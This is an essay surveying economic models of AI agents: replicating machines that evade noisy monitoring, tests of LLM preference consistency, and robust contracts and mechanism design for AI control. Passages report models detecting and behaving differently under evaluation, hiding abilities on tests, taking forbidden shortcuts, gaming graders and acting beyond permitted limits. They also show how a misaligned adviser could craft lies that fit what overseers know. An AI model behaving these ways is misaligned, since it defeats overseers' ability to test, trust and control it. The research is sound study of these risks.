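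One commenter on Kulveit's essay asked for a clear case in which a model's conclusion fails. Forecasts of explosive growth, or of workers earning a shrinking share of income, seem to hold whether or not AI systems own property or influence what people want. On this view, Trammell and Patel needed only to state that they assume AI systems are aligned and that law and markets survive. Kulveit answered that calling AI systems "aligned" leaves unclear whose aims they serve. A philanthropist might, for example, set up a foundation to advance science, put AI systems in charge because they are more reliable trustees than people, and tell them to reinvest everything it earns. If enough founders did the same, people could end up with almost none of the world's income even though no AI system had disobeyed anyone. Kulveit's answer matters for claims about who gets the wealth, but much less for claims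 about how fast it grows.

Another commenter pointed out that economists do study where property rights come from. Harold Demsetz argued that people create and enforce property rights when the benefits exceed the cost of enforcement. If AI lowers the cost of monitoring, his theory implies that people will define property more finely and defend it more fiercely. This is a serious objection to the claim that economists can only take property as given, but it leaves open whose property the new enforcers would defend, which is Kulveit's main worry. The same commenter argued that prices would still gather scattered information even if AI systems owned capital and people's preferences were easy to change. That may well be true, but prices would then reflect what AI systems want as well as what people want.

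Kulveit acknowledges exceptions, and the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho is among those who treat politics as part of the problem. Carvalho compares the possible effects of AI to the cultural devastation that colonialism brought to indigenous societies, and recommends competition policy and changes to political institutions. An economist discussing Kulveit's essay said such work is rare because journals accept small changes to familiar models much more readily than unfamiliar assumptions.

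### An economy that ends up making only machines

Even familiar economic models can have catastrophic outcomes. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes 2024, first circulated in 2023) adds machines that build machines to a textbook competitive economy. The software in each machine first makes a set number of copies of the machine, including the software, and then uses the remaining output for goods that people consume. People control only how much electricity each machine gets, and the total supply is fixed. Machines last for one round of production, so the economy has to keep replacing them.

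Suppose, for example, that there are 50 units of electricity, and a machine that receives *e* units produces 9*e*/(1 + *e*) units of output. Each new machine uses up one unit of output.

| Machines | Output per machine | Total output | Needed to replace machines | Left for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.5 | 225 | 50 | 175 |
| 100 | 3 | 300 | 100 | 200 |
| 200 | 1.8 | 360 | 200 | 160 |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 400 | 0 |

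People do best with 100 machines, each of which makes one copy of itself and two units of consumer goods. Suppose a copying error creates a machine that makes 1.1 copies of itself before it makes consumer goods. It isn't hostile or even clever, but if nobody can tell it from the others, it gets as much electricity as they do, and its descendants increase by 10% in each generation. As the number of machines grows, each gets less electricity and produces less. The growth stops only at 400 machines, when each has just enough electricity to replace itself and makes no consumer goods.

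Markets can prevent this if buyers understand the software perfectly. In the example, electricity costs 4 per unit and each machine uses half a unit. The owner of a good machine pays 1 for the machine and 2 for electricity, then sells the copy for 1 and the consumer goods for 2, and so breaks even. The faulty machine makes only 1.9 units of consumer goods. If buyers recognise its copies and refuse to pay for them, its owner would spend 2 on electricity to earn 1.9, even if the machine were free, so the owner leaves it switched off. If the copies still sold for 1 each, the owner would break even and keep the machine running.

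Ely and Szentes are mostly interested in the case between complete ignorance and perfect understanding, where buyers see a noisy measurement of how many copies a machine made. Suppose the measurement is never off by more than 0.1, and large errors are rarer than small ones. A good machine can then have any reading up to 1.1, so only a higher reading proves that something is wrong. If people destroy all the copies made by any machine with a reading above 1.1, the average number of surviving copies is the number made times the chance of escaping detection.

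| Largest measurement error | Copies made | Chance of detection | Average surviving copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.05 | 12.5% | 0.919 |
| 0.1 | 1.01 | 0.5% | 1.005 |
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 50% | 0.505 |
| 0.01 | 1.0001 | 0.005% | 1.00005 |

A faulty line dies out if the last number is below 1 and spreads if it is above 1. Making the measurement ten times more precise stops the machine that makes 1.01 copies, but one that makes 1.0001 still spreads. Halving the fault halves the machine's reproductive advantage but cuts its chance of detection to a quarter, so a small enough fault always spreads. Ely and Szentes prove that, with any imperfect monitoring of this kind, the only stable equilibrium is one where people consume nothing. They don't work out how long the economy would take to reach it.

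The result depends on monitoring that is worst at catching the smallest faults. In the paper's terms, a machine that makes *h* copies multiplies by at least

*h* × *G*(1 + *a* − *h*),

where *a* is the largest possible measurement error and *G* gives the probability that the error is below a given size. When *h* is just above 1, this expression rises with *h* at a rate of 1 − *g*(*a*), where *g*(*a*) is the probability density of the largest error. Ely and Szentes assume that the density has no sudden jumps, so it must fall to zero at *a*, and the rate is therefore 1. If every error between −0.1 and 0.1 were equally likely instead, people would catch the machine that makes 1.01 copies 5% of the time. On average 0.96 copies would survive, and the line would die out.

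The assumption that errors fade smoothly is natural for measurements of performance, but people can check software in other ways. For example, comparing a program with an approved original reveals a one-character change as easily as a complete rewrite. That would stop copying errors, but not faults that arise when one AI system trains a different one, which Ely and Szentes also have in mind. The buyers in their model are also unusually trusting. Everyone expects all machines to be good, so a reading of 1.09 makes nobody suspicious. The model also leaves out governments, which could ration electricity or ban a type of machine as consumption fell.

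When the paper appeared, the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2023) welcomed it as a formal model of claims that had lacked one, and suggested three changes. Rising costs might slow the machines' reproduction, better contracts might control them, and faulty machines might crowd out other machines instead of people. Rising costs would probably change little, because the fixed electricity supply already makes each extra machine less productive, which limits the number of machines but does not protect consumption. Contracts would not help with these machines, which have no preferences and so cannot respond to a reward. The third suggestion seems more promising, since people might lose much less if machines competed mainly with one another.

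In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich object more broadly to arguments from natural selection. They argue that even a ruthless market need not favour selfish AI as long as people choose which systems to reproduce, much as breeders choose docile dogs. But they accept that AI systems which multiplied without human supervision could be a grave danger, a point Boudry repeats in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026). The machines in Ely and Szentes's model are close to that condition, because each one loads its own software onto every machine it builds, and people can switch it off but cannot reinstall the original software.

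## Do AI agents choose consistently enough to be modelled as rational?

Auctions, contracts and liability rules work only on agents with preferences, which the machines in Ely and Szentes's economy lack. To have preferences, an agent must rank possible results in roughly the same way from one choice to the next. Economists can test for this without asking the agent what it prefers.

### How economists test for consistency

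Suppose a shopper has $10 to spend on apples and pears. Overnight the two prices switch, and the shopper buys a different basket.

| Day | Apples | Pears | Basket bought | Its cost | Cost of the other day's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $1 | $2 | 2 apples, 4 pears | $10 | $8 |
| Tuesday | $2 | $1 | 4 apples, 2 pears | $10 | $8 |

On Monday the shopper could have bought Tuesday's basket and had $2 left, so Monday's purchase reveals a preference for Monday's basket. Tuesday's purchase reveals the opposite preference in the same way. If the shopper always prefers more fruit to less, no stable preference explains both purchases.

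Choices can also contradict each other across three or more options. If someone's purchases reveal that they like A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, they must not buy C when A costs less. Economists call this rule the generalised axiom of revealed preference. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces it to Paul Samuelson's work in 1938. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that a finite set of purchases obeys the rule exactly when some well-behaved utility function could have produced them.

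Few choosers are perfectly consistent, so economists also measure how close they come. The usual score, the critical cost efficiency index, is the largest share of the budget that we can count without finding a contradiction. If we count only $8 of the shopper's $10 each day, the other basket no longer leaves any change and the contradiction disappears. The shopper scores 0.8, while a fully consistent shopper scores 1.

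A score of 1 can be easy to get. A program that always spends half its money on apples and half on pears will score 1, although it has no taste for either. If prices stay the same and only the budget changes, even random spending will pass, as long as it uses the whole budget. An AI agent that passes a good test may still choose differently when it faces the same choice in another setting, or behave differently in real use than in an experiment.

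### Consistency within one prompt

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) reports one of the fullest recent tests, in which twelve models from six developers had to choose between investment portfolios. Each portfolio had an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures how far returns tend to stray from their average. The models had to answer with one letter.

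The single letter makes the mathematics simple. Before a language model produces a word, it gives every word or word fragment in its vocabulary a score, and the software turns the scores into probabilities. If the scores for the letters A and B are *a* and *b*, and the model picks one of the two, it picks A with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(*a* − *b*)/τ)),

where τ, the temperature, controls how random the output is. At a temperature of 1, a lead of 1 gives A a 73% chance and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. Economists have used the same formula for human choices since the 1970s, but they have to infer people's scores from what they choose. Buchanan and Foster could read the scores directly in the seven models whose parameters are public. For the other five, they mostly estimated the probabilities by asking each question many times.

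| Test | What a consistent model does | Lowest and highest score (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Answers with one of the letters on offer | 0.758 to 1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Treats two identical portfolios alike | 0.000 to 0.836 |
| Monotonicity | Prefers a portfolio with a higher return and less risk | 1.000 for all |
| Continuity | Changes its preference smoothly as a portfolio gradually changes | 1.000 for all |
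| Transitivity | Never ranks X above Y, Y above Z and Z above X | 0.857 to 1.000 |
| Independence | Keeps the same relative preference between two portfolios when a worse third one appears | 0.122 to 0.920 |

The models did well where one option was clearly better, and circular rankings were rare. They did badly on reflexivity because most of them tended to pick whichever option was in a particular position on the list, usually the first. Buchanan and Foster consider this harmless when the portfolios are identical, since the investor gets the same thing either way. But position can decide a close choice between different portfolios. Suppose a model scores portfolio Y 0.5 higher than X, then adds 1 to the score of whichever comes first. It picks X 62% of the time when X comes first and 18% of the time when Y does.

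Buchanan and Foster presented each pair in both orders and averaged out this order bonus before scoring most of the other tests. This is the right way to measure a model's preferences, but it overstates the consistency of an AI agent that reads a page of listings once, in the order the shop chose.

The models' violations of independence were more serious. Adding a portfolio that nobody should want changed how strongly they preferred one of the original two to the other, though it seldom changed which one they preferred. Marketers exploit a similar weakness in people when they add a poor third option to make one of the others look more attractive.

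All twelve models were averse to risk, but not equally. Buchanan and Foster describe the value of a portfolio with expected return μ and standard deviation σ as

μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where a higher β means a stronger dislike of risk. Their estimates run from 0.0031 for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B to 0.0114 for Mistral's Ministral-3-8B. Take a safe portfolio with a return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and a risky one with 12% and 30%. With these estimates, the Qwen model values the safe one at 4.6 and the risky one at 8.8, while the Mistral model values them at 3.6 and 0.1. An investor who gave both models the same vague instruction would probably end up with quite different savings.

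These results come from models that don't reason before they answer, and the newest closed model in the group, Claude Sonnet 4.6, is well behind the best models of December 2026. Reasoning may help, but it doesn't always. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), Qwen3 models took a standard questionnaire that offers less money now or more later. Reasoning step by step made the smaller models lean even more towards the earlier payment. Closer probing found no stable trade-off between time and money like the one people have.

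Earlier results had looked better. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen and colleagues (2023) had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 divide budgets in choices about risk, time, sharing with others and food, and ran a parallel experiment with 347 Americans. According to *Revealed Rationality* (2026), the model's average efficiency score was above 0.997 in every domain, higher than people get in comparable experiments. But each choice involved only two goods, there were fairly few budgets, and the half-and-half program would also have scored a perfect 1 on them.

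Models from the same period did much worse on tests of economic skill. Hadfield and Koh cite the STEER tests by Raman and colleagues, in which the best model of 2024, GPT-4 Turbo, did only 33% better than guessing at problems of strategy. In the 2025 version, almost all models barely beat guessing when working out how a firm should maximise its profit. These scores are now out of date, and GPT-5-mini's nearly perfect bids in some second-price auctions show how fast such skills have improved. Skill is also different from consistency. A model may calculate an expected profit correctly and still have no stable attitude to risk, because no calculation determines how much risk to accept.

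### The same choice in a different setting

The best-known evidence for stable preferences comes from *Utility Engineering*, by Mazeika and colleagues (2025). They had 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, then looked for the set of utilities that best explained each model's choices. A single set of utilities fitted the choices of more capable models better. The rankings were also stable across translation into seven languages and changes in phrasing, capital letters and labels.

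In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) thought these changes were too superficial. A model in real use usually makes choices in the middle of a task, so they had five models choose while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and with no task. They collected more than 1.2 million choices.

In one experiment, Trhlik and colleagues had the models compare 15 countries on six traits, such as which has the more interesting culture. For each model and trait, they tested whether the choices differed between each pair of settings, and found significant differences in 37% of the 300 tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the least stable, with significant differences in 33 of its 60 tests, and the small Llama-3.1-8B was the most stable, with 15. Some of Sonnet's differences were on which countries have a higher life expectancy, where the kind of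 text it was writing should not affect the answer.

In a second experiment, with 50 outcomes, the models ranked outcomes in broadly the same order across settings, but the strength of their preferences varied. The rate at which a model traded one outcome for another, such as lives in one region for lives in another, typically changed by a factor of about 2.5 between settings. A model that treated ten lives in one place as worth ten elsewhere when writing an essay might treat them as worth 25 when writing a Reddit post. This casts more doubt on the precise exchange rates that people have drawn from such studies than on the rankings.

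In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang and Diggans (2026) had nine open-weight models generate preferences about air travel, restaurants and consumer products, and found that the choice of model mattered more than the wording of the prompt. Like Mazeika and colleagues, they varied the wording and order of the request. Trhlik and colleagues also found that rewording matters far less than a change of task. The results seem to conflict, but they are consistent if a model's preferences are fairly steady within a task and differ somewhat between tasks.

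A model's choices also depend on what it knows about its user. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) has models act as travel agents and infers from their choices how much extra they would pay for a feature such as a better view. The amounts varied greatly with the type and quantity of information about the traveller. Some of that variation is desirable, since a good travel agent should spend differently for a honeymoon than for a sales trip. Wen (2025), cited in *Revealed Rationality*, found an effect that is harder to defend. Telling a model to act as an expert, such as an economist, made its budget choices substantially less consistent.

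Hadfield and Koh were already cautious about this in 2025. They cited work by Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell challenging the idea that language models have stable preferences that users can steer. They hoped that benchmarks of agents' behaviour, such as the one by Fish and colleagues, would fill some of the gaps.

A defender of the rational model can reply that the setting is part of the choice. It is not irrational to want an umbrella in the rain but not in the sun. This is a fair reply to some of the evidence, but if every new setting counts as a new choice, no behaviour can contradict the theory, and choices in one setting can't be used to predict choices in another. To make predictions, an economist has to know which features of a setting affect an AI agent's choices, and researchers have only begun to identify them.

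### Preferences that do not motivate

Even a stable ranking may have no influence on what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first asked seven models to choose between outcomes, such as saving the lives of people of different nationalities or adopting different policies. The utilities they fitted predicted 94.4% of the choices held back for checking, so by this measure the models were very consistent.

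Zhou and Ackerman then gave the models writing tasks, including essays, translations and summaries of grant proposals. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would pay for a certain outcome if the model's entry won. Sometimes the model had ranked this outcome high, and sometimes low. Other models judged pairs of entries without knowing what the sponsor had promised.

| Comparison | How often the first entry won |
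|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome, against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong plea to do well, against no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer, against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause, against no cause | 40.5% |

A result of 50% would mean no effect, so the models' own preferences made no detectable difference to their work. The second row rules out that they were already doing their best, and the last row shows that they did not simply ignore what the sponsor would pay for. They may never have believed in the sponsor, or writing quality may be a poor measure of motivation. Still, the result is a warning for anyone who hopes to control AI agents with bonds or a special currency, because a model that reliably chooses $100 over $50 on a questionnaire may work no harder for the larger amount.

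### Behaviour in tests and in real use

Hadfield and Koh thought that AI agents would make good subjects for economic experiments partly because, for the foreseeable future, the agents could not distinguish the laboratory from the real world. An experimenter could describe a million-dollar deal and the agent would have to treat it as real. This was already doubtful, because two months earlier *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) had shown that a simple statistical method could separate test prompts from real ones using the internal activity of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B.

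The most capable models now often suspect that they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a test in which a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an evaluation of its alignment. Models may also not disclose such suspicions. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank IAPS, cites tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions.

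A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters to an experimenter only if it changes what the model does. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that Anthropic's analysis linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts. Anthropic gave little indication of whether the choices got better or worse, though one might expect a model to behave better when it thinks someone is watching.

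Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's true purpose raised its success rate substantially, and telling it a false purpose lowered it. The gap was largest in the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

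An informal experiment on a newer model gave a different result. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs of one task, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line explaining that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. The experiment was a few days' work on one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative. The two findings may be compatible, because a line about measuring behaviour gives the model a strong hint about the purpose of the test.

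*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Mythos 5 often made the opposite mistake, reasoning that real people were part of a simulation.

Cheap experiments on language models are less useful because a model that takes part in an artificial auction has to guess what the experimenter wants. It might bid as a textbook recommends, imitate human mistakes or try to get a bargain for its imaginary owner. Human volunteers also try to please the experimenter. Economists reduce that problem by paying them according to their choices, but nobody has an equally dependable way to give a language model an incentive.

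Repeating the experiment does not show how a model behaves in real use either. If a model bids $90 for a bicycle in tests and $80 in use, a thousand test auctions will give a precise estimate of the $90 bid but will not reveal the $80 one. Shah and colleagues could run that many cheaply because nothing was at stake. Project Deal came closer to real use, but a single market took a week.

Comparisons between two sets of rules are probably more reliable than forecasts of actual prices. If a model bids $10 more in every kind of auction because it suspects a test, the experiment will still show which auction raises more money. But the model might form different ideas about the test's purpose in a rising-clock auction than in a sealed-bid one, and then even the comparison would be misleading.

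### Consistent but dangerous

Inconsistent preferences hurt the agent's owner first. Suppose an AI agent prefers bicycle A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay $5 for each swap. A trader who offers it the three swaps in turn ends up with $15 of the owner's money, and the agent has the bicycle it started with. Training that removes the cycle protects the owner and also makes the agent better at pursuing whatever it ranks highest, because it no longer undoes its own work.

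Mazeika and colleagues see growing coherence as a reason for concern. Some of the models they tested ranked their own well-being above that of people. A model that consistently held such a preference would act on it whenever it could, and so would do more harm than one that held it only now and then.

Zhou and Ackerman's results are somewhat reassuring, because a ranking that doesn't affect behaviour can't do much damage. But the dangerous preference may be one that researchers didn't measure. The late o3 snapshots that Højmark and colleagues tested acted on what they believed their grader rewarded, and their choices between countries or policies would not have revealed that.

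Economists also usually assume that preferences are complete, meaning that an agent can compare any two options. Completeness can be a fault in an agent that acts for someone else. Suppose a user asks for a light, cheap bicycle, and the agent finds a heavy one for $50 and a light one for $80. Unless the user has said how much more they would pay for a lighter bicycle, the instruction doesn't determine which one to buy, and a good assistant would ask. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that frontier models systematically fail to notice when preferences leave a choice open in this way. An agent built on such a model may buy a bicycle that the user never authorised and present it as what the user wanted.

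An agent that always filled in missing information the same way would pass every test of consistency. Buchanan and Foster's completeness test rewards a model for picking one of the lettered options, so a model that asked what the money was for would score lower.

Buchanan and Foster also trained an open-weight model to have particular attitudes to risk, and its choices matched their targets closely. A cautious saver could use this method to get an equally cautious agent, but a broker who earns a commission on risky products could use it to give the same saver a bolder agent that would be just as easy to model.

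### Evidence that would settle the question

A good test would be to estimate an AI agent's preferences from one set of choices and use them to predict what it does in unfamiliar settings and with real money. Zhou and Ackerman's 94.4% accuracy applies to further choices of the same kind. If accuracy stayed near that level when an agent spent a real budget over many steps, economists could reasonably treat the agent as rational for most purposes. If it fell close to chance, the estimated preferences would describe only the agent's answers to the questionnaire. The predictions should also be more accurate than those from crude rules, such as assuming that the agent buys the first listing.

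Tests of rationality should be harder to pass by chance. *Revealed Rationality* points out that richer settings would make the tests stricter, and that the data are much easier to collect from language models than from people. Researchers could give a model hundreds of budgets with ten goods instead of a few dozen with two, and let it reason first and use its normal tools, as AI agents do at work.

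Researchers could reduce the effect of test awareness by starting from real requests. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes taking recent user conversations, removing identifying details and having a new model respond in place of the old one. An economist could do the same with shopping requests and change only the prices. Real requests would give the model fewer signs that it is being tested, although a simulated shop or payment page might still reveal the test.

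Few economists can currently test whether AI agents choose consistently when acting for real users. OpenAI acknowledges that users' conversations are private and that outside evaluators generally cannot see them, so the companies best placed to test AI agents are the ones that sell them. Payment firms and marketplaces have records of what agents bought and at what price, but without the users' instructions, nobody can tell whether an agent's purchases changed because it chose inconsistently or because the user wanted something else.

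## Do contracts still work when an AI agent has options its principal did not foresee?

An agent with consistent preferences is predictable only to someone who knows what it can do. In the earlier example of hidden effort, the principal knew both of the agent's options. Most principal-agent models likewise assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take.

Stories about AI accidents depend on an action that nobody anticipated. Carlier and Davidson discuss one by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which people ask a machine to stop the oceans from becoming more acidic. The machine invents a catalyst that quickly restores the water, but the reaction uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and everyone slowly suffocates. A contract that paid for less acidic oceans would reward the machine in full, because the people who wrote it hadn't thought of the oxygen.

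### Principals who overlook something

A few economists have modelled principals who don't foresee everything an agent can do. In one model that Carlier and Davidson describe, an employer doesn't realise that a worker can improve short-term results at the expense of the firm's future. The worker does so, and the employer loses money.

Carlier and Davidson doubt that more models of this kind would help much with AI. The modeller decides which action the principal has overlooked and how harmful it is, and the conclusion follows almost immediately. But disagreements about AI accidents are mostly about whether a designer would overlook something catastrophic, and the model takes that as given. For example, the AI scientist Yann LeCun thinks that simple terms in a system's objective can easily prevent harmful actions. No contract model could show whether his terms covered every harmful action.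 The modeller would also have to guess what a superintelligent system might do.

They also searched extensively for models in which the principal is less capable than the agent, and spoke with several contract theorists, but found only two. Economists who study unequal abilities usually ask how firms exploit other people's mistakes, and in those models the firm is both the principal and the more capable party. The modest rents in published models are therefore weak evidence about the rents an agent could earn if it can out-think its principal.

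Hanson replied that real employers overlook things all the time, so economists would have good reason to model oversights if models without them failed to explain many real problems of delegation. As in his argument with Christiano, he put the burden of proof on those who think AI is different. Carlier and Davidson answered that the economists they had consulted found the conclusions of such models too obvious to teach them much, and Hanson responded that the conclusions of supply and demand are fairly obvious too.

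He was right that a simple model can be useful, and economists already had one for unknown actions. The modeller doesn't specify the missing actions, so the model avoids the guesswork that worried Carlier and Davidson. It gives the least the principal can expect, whatever those actions turn out to be.

### Sharing a fixed fraction of the output

Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, considers a principal who knows some of the agent's possible actions but not whether there are others, and who judges each contract by its worst possible result. Suppose the one known action produces output worth 100 and costs the agent 25, and the principal offers the agent half of whatever it produces. The known action would leave the agent with 50 − 25 = 25, so it will choose another action only if that also leaves it with at least 25. Since no action costs less than nothing, the agent's pay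 must be at least 25 whichever action it chooses. The principal receives the other half of the output, so it also gets at least 25.

The principal can end up with little more than this minimum. If the agent discovers a free shortcut that produces only 51, it will take the shortcut and earn 25.50, and the principal will also get 25.50 instead of 50.

For an agent's share *s* and a known action that produces *y* at cost *c*, the principal's guaranteed minimum is

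(1 − *s*)/*s* × (*sy* − *c*).

The first part is what the principal receives for each unit of the agent's pay, and the second is what the agent can secure for itself. *Robust contracting under double moral hazard* (2023) gives an example with a smaller share, in which the agent keeps a quarter of the output. If the agent can secure 1,000 for itself, the principal can count on at least 3,000 without knowing what the agent will do.

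| Agent's share | Agent's gain from the known action | Principal's guaranteed minimum | Principal's income from the known action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5 | 11.7 | 70 |
| 40% | 15 | 22.5 | 60 |
| 50% | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| 60% | 35 | 23.3 | 40 |

The best share is the square root of *c*/*y*, which is one half here. The principal gives up some profit for the guarantee. If it were certain that no other action existed, it would offer only 25% and keep 75.

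Other contracts can do much worse. Suppose the principal pays a bonus of 50 for any output of at least 60. The known action still leaves the agent with 25. But if the agent finds a free action that produces 60 just over half the time and nothing otherwise, it will choose that action, leaving the principal with about 5 on average. Carroll proves that, under quite general conditions, no contract guarantees the principal more than the best fixed-share contract does. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026) describes a similar result for a principal who knows the cost and average output of every action but not how widely the output varies.

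The formula doesn't include the agent's intelligence, and the minimum is the same whether the agent has two unknown actions or a million. This strongly supports Hanson's view that cleverer agents need not be worse for their principals. However, it holds only if the output includes everything the principal cares about. In Russell's story, paying the agent half the value of less acidic oceans would not have saved anyone, because that value doesn't count human lives.

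### When an unknown action can do great damage

Now suppose the agent also has an action that costs nothing and produces 250 or −1,000 with equal probability. The agent's pay cannot go below zero, so it gets 125 if the gamble succeeds and nothing if it fails.

| Action | Agent's average gain | Principal's average result |
|---|---|---|
| Known action | 25 | 50 |
| Gamble | 62.5 | −437.5 |

The agent takes the gamble. The principal keeps 125 when it succeeds but bears the whole loss of 1,000 when it fails. The agent would make the same choice if the possible loss were a million, so the contract no longer guarantees the principal anything.

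A different share wouldn't help, because with a share of *s* the agent gets 125*s* from the gamble and 100*s* − 25 from the known action, which is always less. A cap on pay helps a little. If the agent could never earn more than 50, this gamble would be worth 25 to it, no better than the known action, but a gamble that succeeded 60% of the time would be worth 30.

The principal could also demand a bond, as some advocates of agent markets propose. With a half share, the agent would need to lose at least 75 when the gamble failed. But if the gamble failed only one time in ten, the bond would have to be at least 875. A principal who doesn't know that the gamble exists can't calculate either amount.

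In its research agenda *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, the UK AI Security Institute notes that Carroll's result assumes the agent has no action, such as corporate sabotage, that could severely harm the principal. The institute doesn't want to assume this about AI agents, so it asks theorists to find the best mechanism without the assumption. They would need to consider that measures that make harm less likely may also make the AI less useful.

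### Listing what is allowed

A principal who can't list every harmful action may still be able to list some acceptable ones and forbid the rest. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026), which the institute helped to fund, studies a designer who knows neither an AI's preferences nor which actions it can take. The designer can reward some actions and prohibit others.

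In one example, the designer sets an AI's permissions after an evaluation, on which a model can deliberately score below its ability but not above it. If the more capable models are also better aligned, the designer can do as well as if it knew each model's abilities and aims, because the badly aligned models can't score high enough to get broad permissions. If the more capable models are worse aligned, the designer would want to restrict high scorers, so the capable models would hide their abilities, and the designer can do no better than to give every model the same permissions.

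Bergemann and colleagues assume that the designer knows the full set of possible actions, but not which of them a particular AI can take. So they don't solve the problem of unforeseen actions, and they leave contracts that are robust in Carroll's sense to future work.

A list of permissions reduces the need for foresight but doesn't remove it. Permission to run code or send emails covers an enormous number of actions, and some may be harmful only in combination. The limits also have to hold, and Carlier and Davidson point out that economic models of restricted agents assume they do. In August 2026 the independent evaluator METR found that AI agents had acted well outside the intended limits of an OpenAI evaluation. According to Knowledge Problem's *What Transactive Energy Already Knows*, the people monitoring the agents had little idea of this until much later.

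### Taking advice from an AI that may be misaligned

An AI system that only gives advice has fewer ways to do harm, because a person still chooses the action. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) studies a designer who must decide which facts about patients to show an AI before asking it who needs treatment. The AI may want to help the designer or to do as much harm as possible.

Suppose doctors know that 40% of patients need a risky treatment, but not which ones. Treating a patient who needs it is worth 1, and treating one who doesn't is worth −1. The doctors show the AI an attribute, such as diet, that divides the patients into groups of 40% and 60%. In the best case, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment and the AI reports this truthfully. The doctors then treat that group and gain an average of 0.4 across all patients.

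In the worst case, the smaller group again contains everyone who needs treatment, but the AI reports that nobody in it does and that two-thirds of the larger group do. Two-thirds of 60% is 40%, so the lie fits what the doctors already know. They treat the larger group, none of whom need it, and lose 0.6 per patient.

The doctors can reduce the risk by showing the AI an attribute that picks out just under 20% of patients. A misaligned AI can still get that group treated. But to get the remaining patients treated, it would have to claim that at least half of them need treatment. That would be more than 40% of all patients, which the doctors would know is false.

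| Patients the attribute picks out | Best case | Worst case | Best choice if the chance of misalignment is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.4 | −0.6 | Below one third |
| Just under 20% | 0.2 | −0.2 | Between one third and one half |
| None | 0 | 0 | Above one half |

The doctors limit the damage by restricting how many decisions the AI can influence, so they don't need to predict how it will lie. This assumes that the AI only makes reports and that those reports must agree with reliable data. The doctors also know the worst that one mistaken treatment can do.

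Dworczak and Smolin (2026), in *Robust Trust*, drop the requirement that reports fit existing data. In their model, an adviser reports honestly with a known probability and may otherwise send any message. They ask how the decision-maker can best use the advice if a misaligned adviser does as much damage as it can.

The answer is to accept moderate reports and discount extreme ones. For example, a doctor might trust any reported probability of disease between 20% and 70%. She would accept a report of 50% but treat a report of 99% as 70%, then combine the result with her own observations. If she reacted strongly to extreme reports, a misaligned adviser could use them to push her into her worst mistakes. But she would also discount an honest warning that the patient almost certainly has the disease.

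When there are only two possibilities, such as disease or no disease, the doctor should ignore an adviser that is aligned half the time or less. Suppose both possibilities are equally likely and the adviser always knows the truth. If it lies half the time, each answer is equally likely to be true or false, so the doctor learns nothing from it.

If a patient has one of ten equally likely diseases, a misaligned adviser has nine wrong answers to choose from. It can make its advice useless only by naming each wrong disease as often as an honest adviser names the right one, which is possible only if the probability that the adviser is honest is 10% or less. Above 10%, the disease it names is more likely than any other. Advice on complicated questions can therefore be worth having even if the AI is probably misaligned, though the benefit may be small. But applying this rule requires knowing the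 probability that the AI is aligned, and nobody has a reliable way to estimate that.

Neither model covers advice to do something new. If Russell's machine had only described its catalyst and let people decide whether to release it, they would have had to judge an action they had never considered. In both models, the person already knows what each action would lead to in each situation, and the adviser only helps identify the situation.

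### Tests that an AI cannot tell from real use

An AI agent that acts for itself needs a different safeguard. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) considers a principal who can't restrict or punish an AI but can test it before use. A misaligned AI that knows when it is being tested behaves well until the principal deploys it, so the test doesn't reveal the misalignment. The paper therefore assumes that the AI can't distinguish a test from real use and doesn't remember earlier tests. A developer could arrange this by resetting the system or running many identical copies.

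Suppose that a misaligned AI gains 9 from behaving badly in real use, loses 1 from behaving well there, and gets nothing if the principal never deploys it. The principal deploys it for one task, and only if it behaves well in all *N* tests. Since the AI can't tell the occasions apart, it has to behave well with the same probability *p* on each. Its expected gain is

*p*^*N* × (9(1 − *p*) − *p*),

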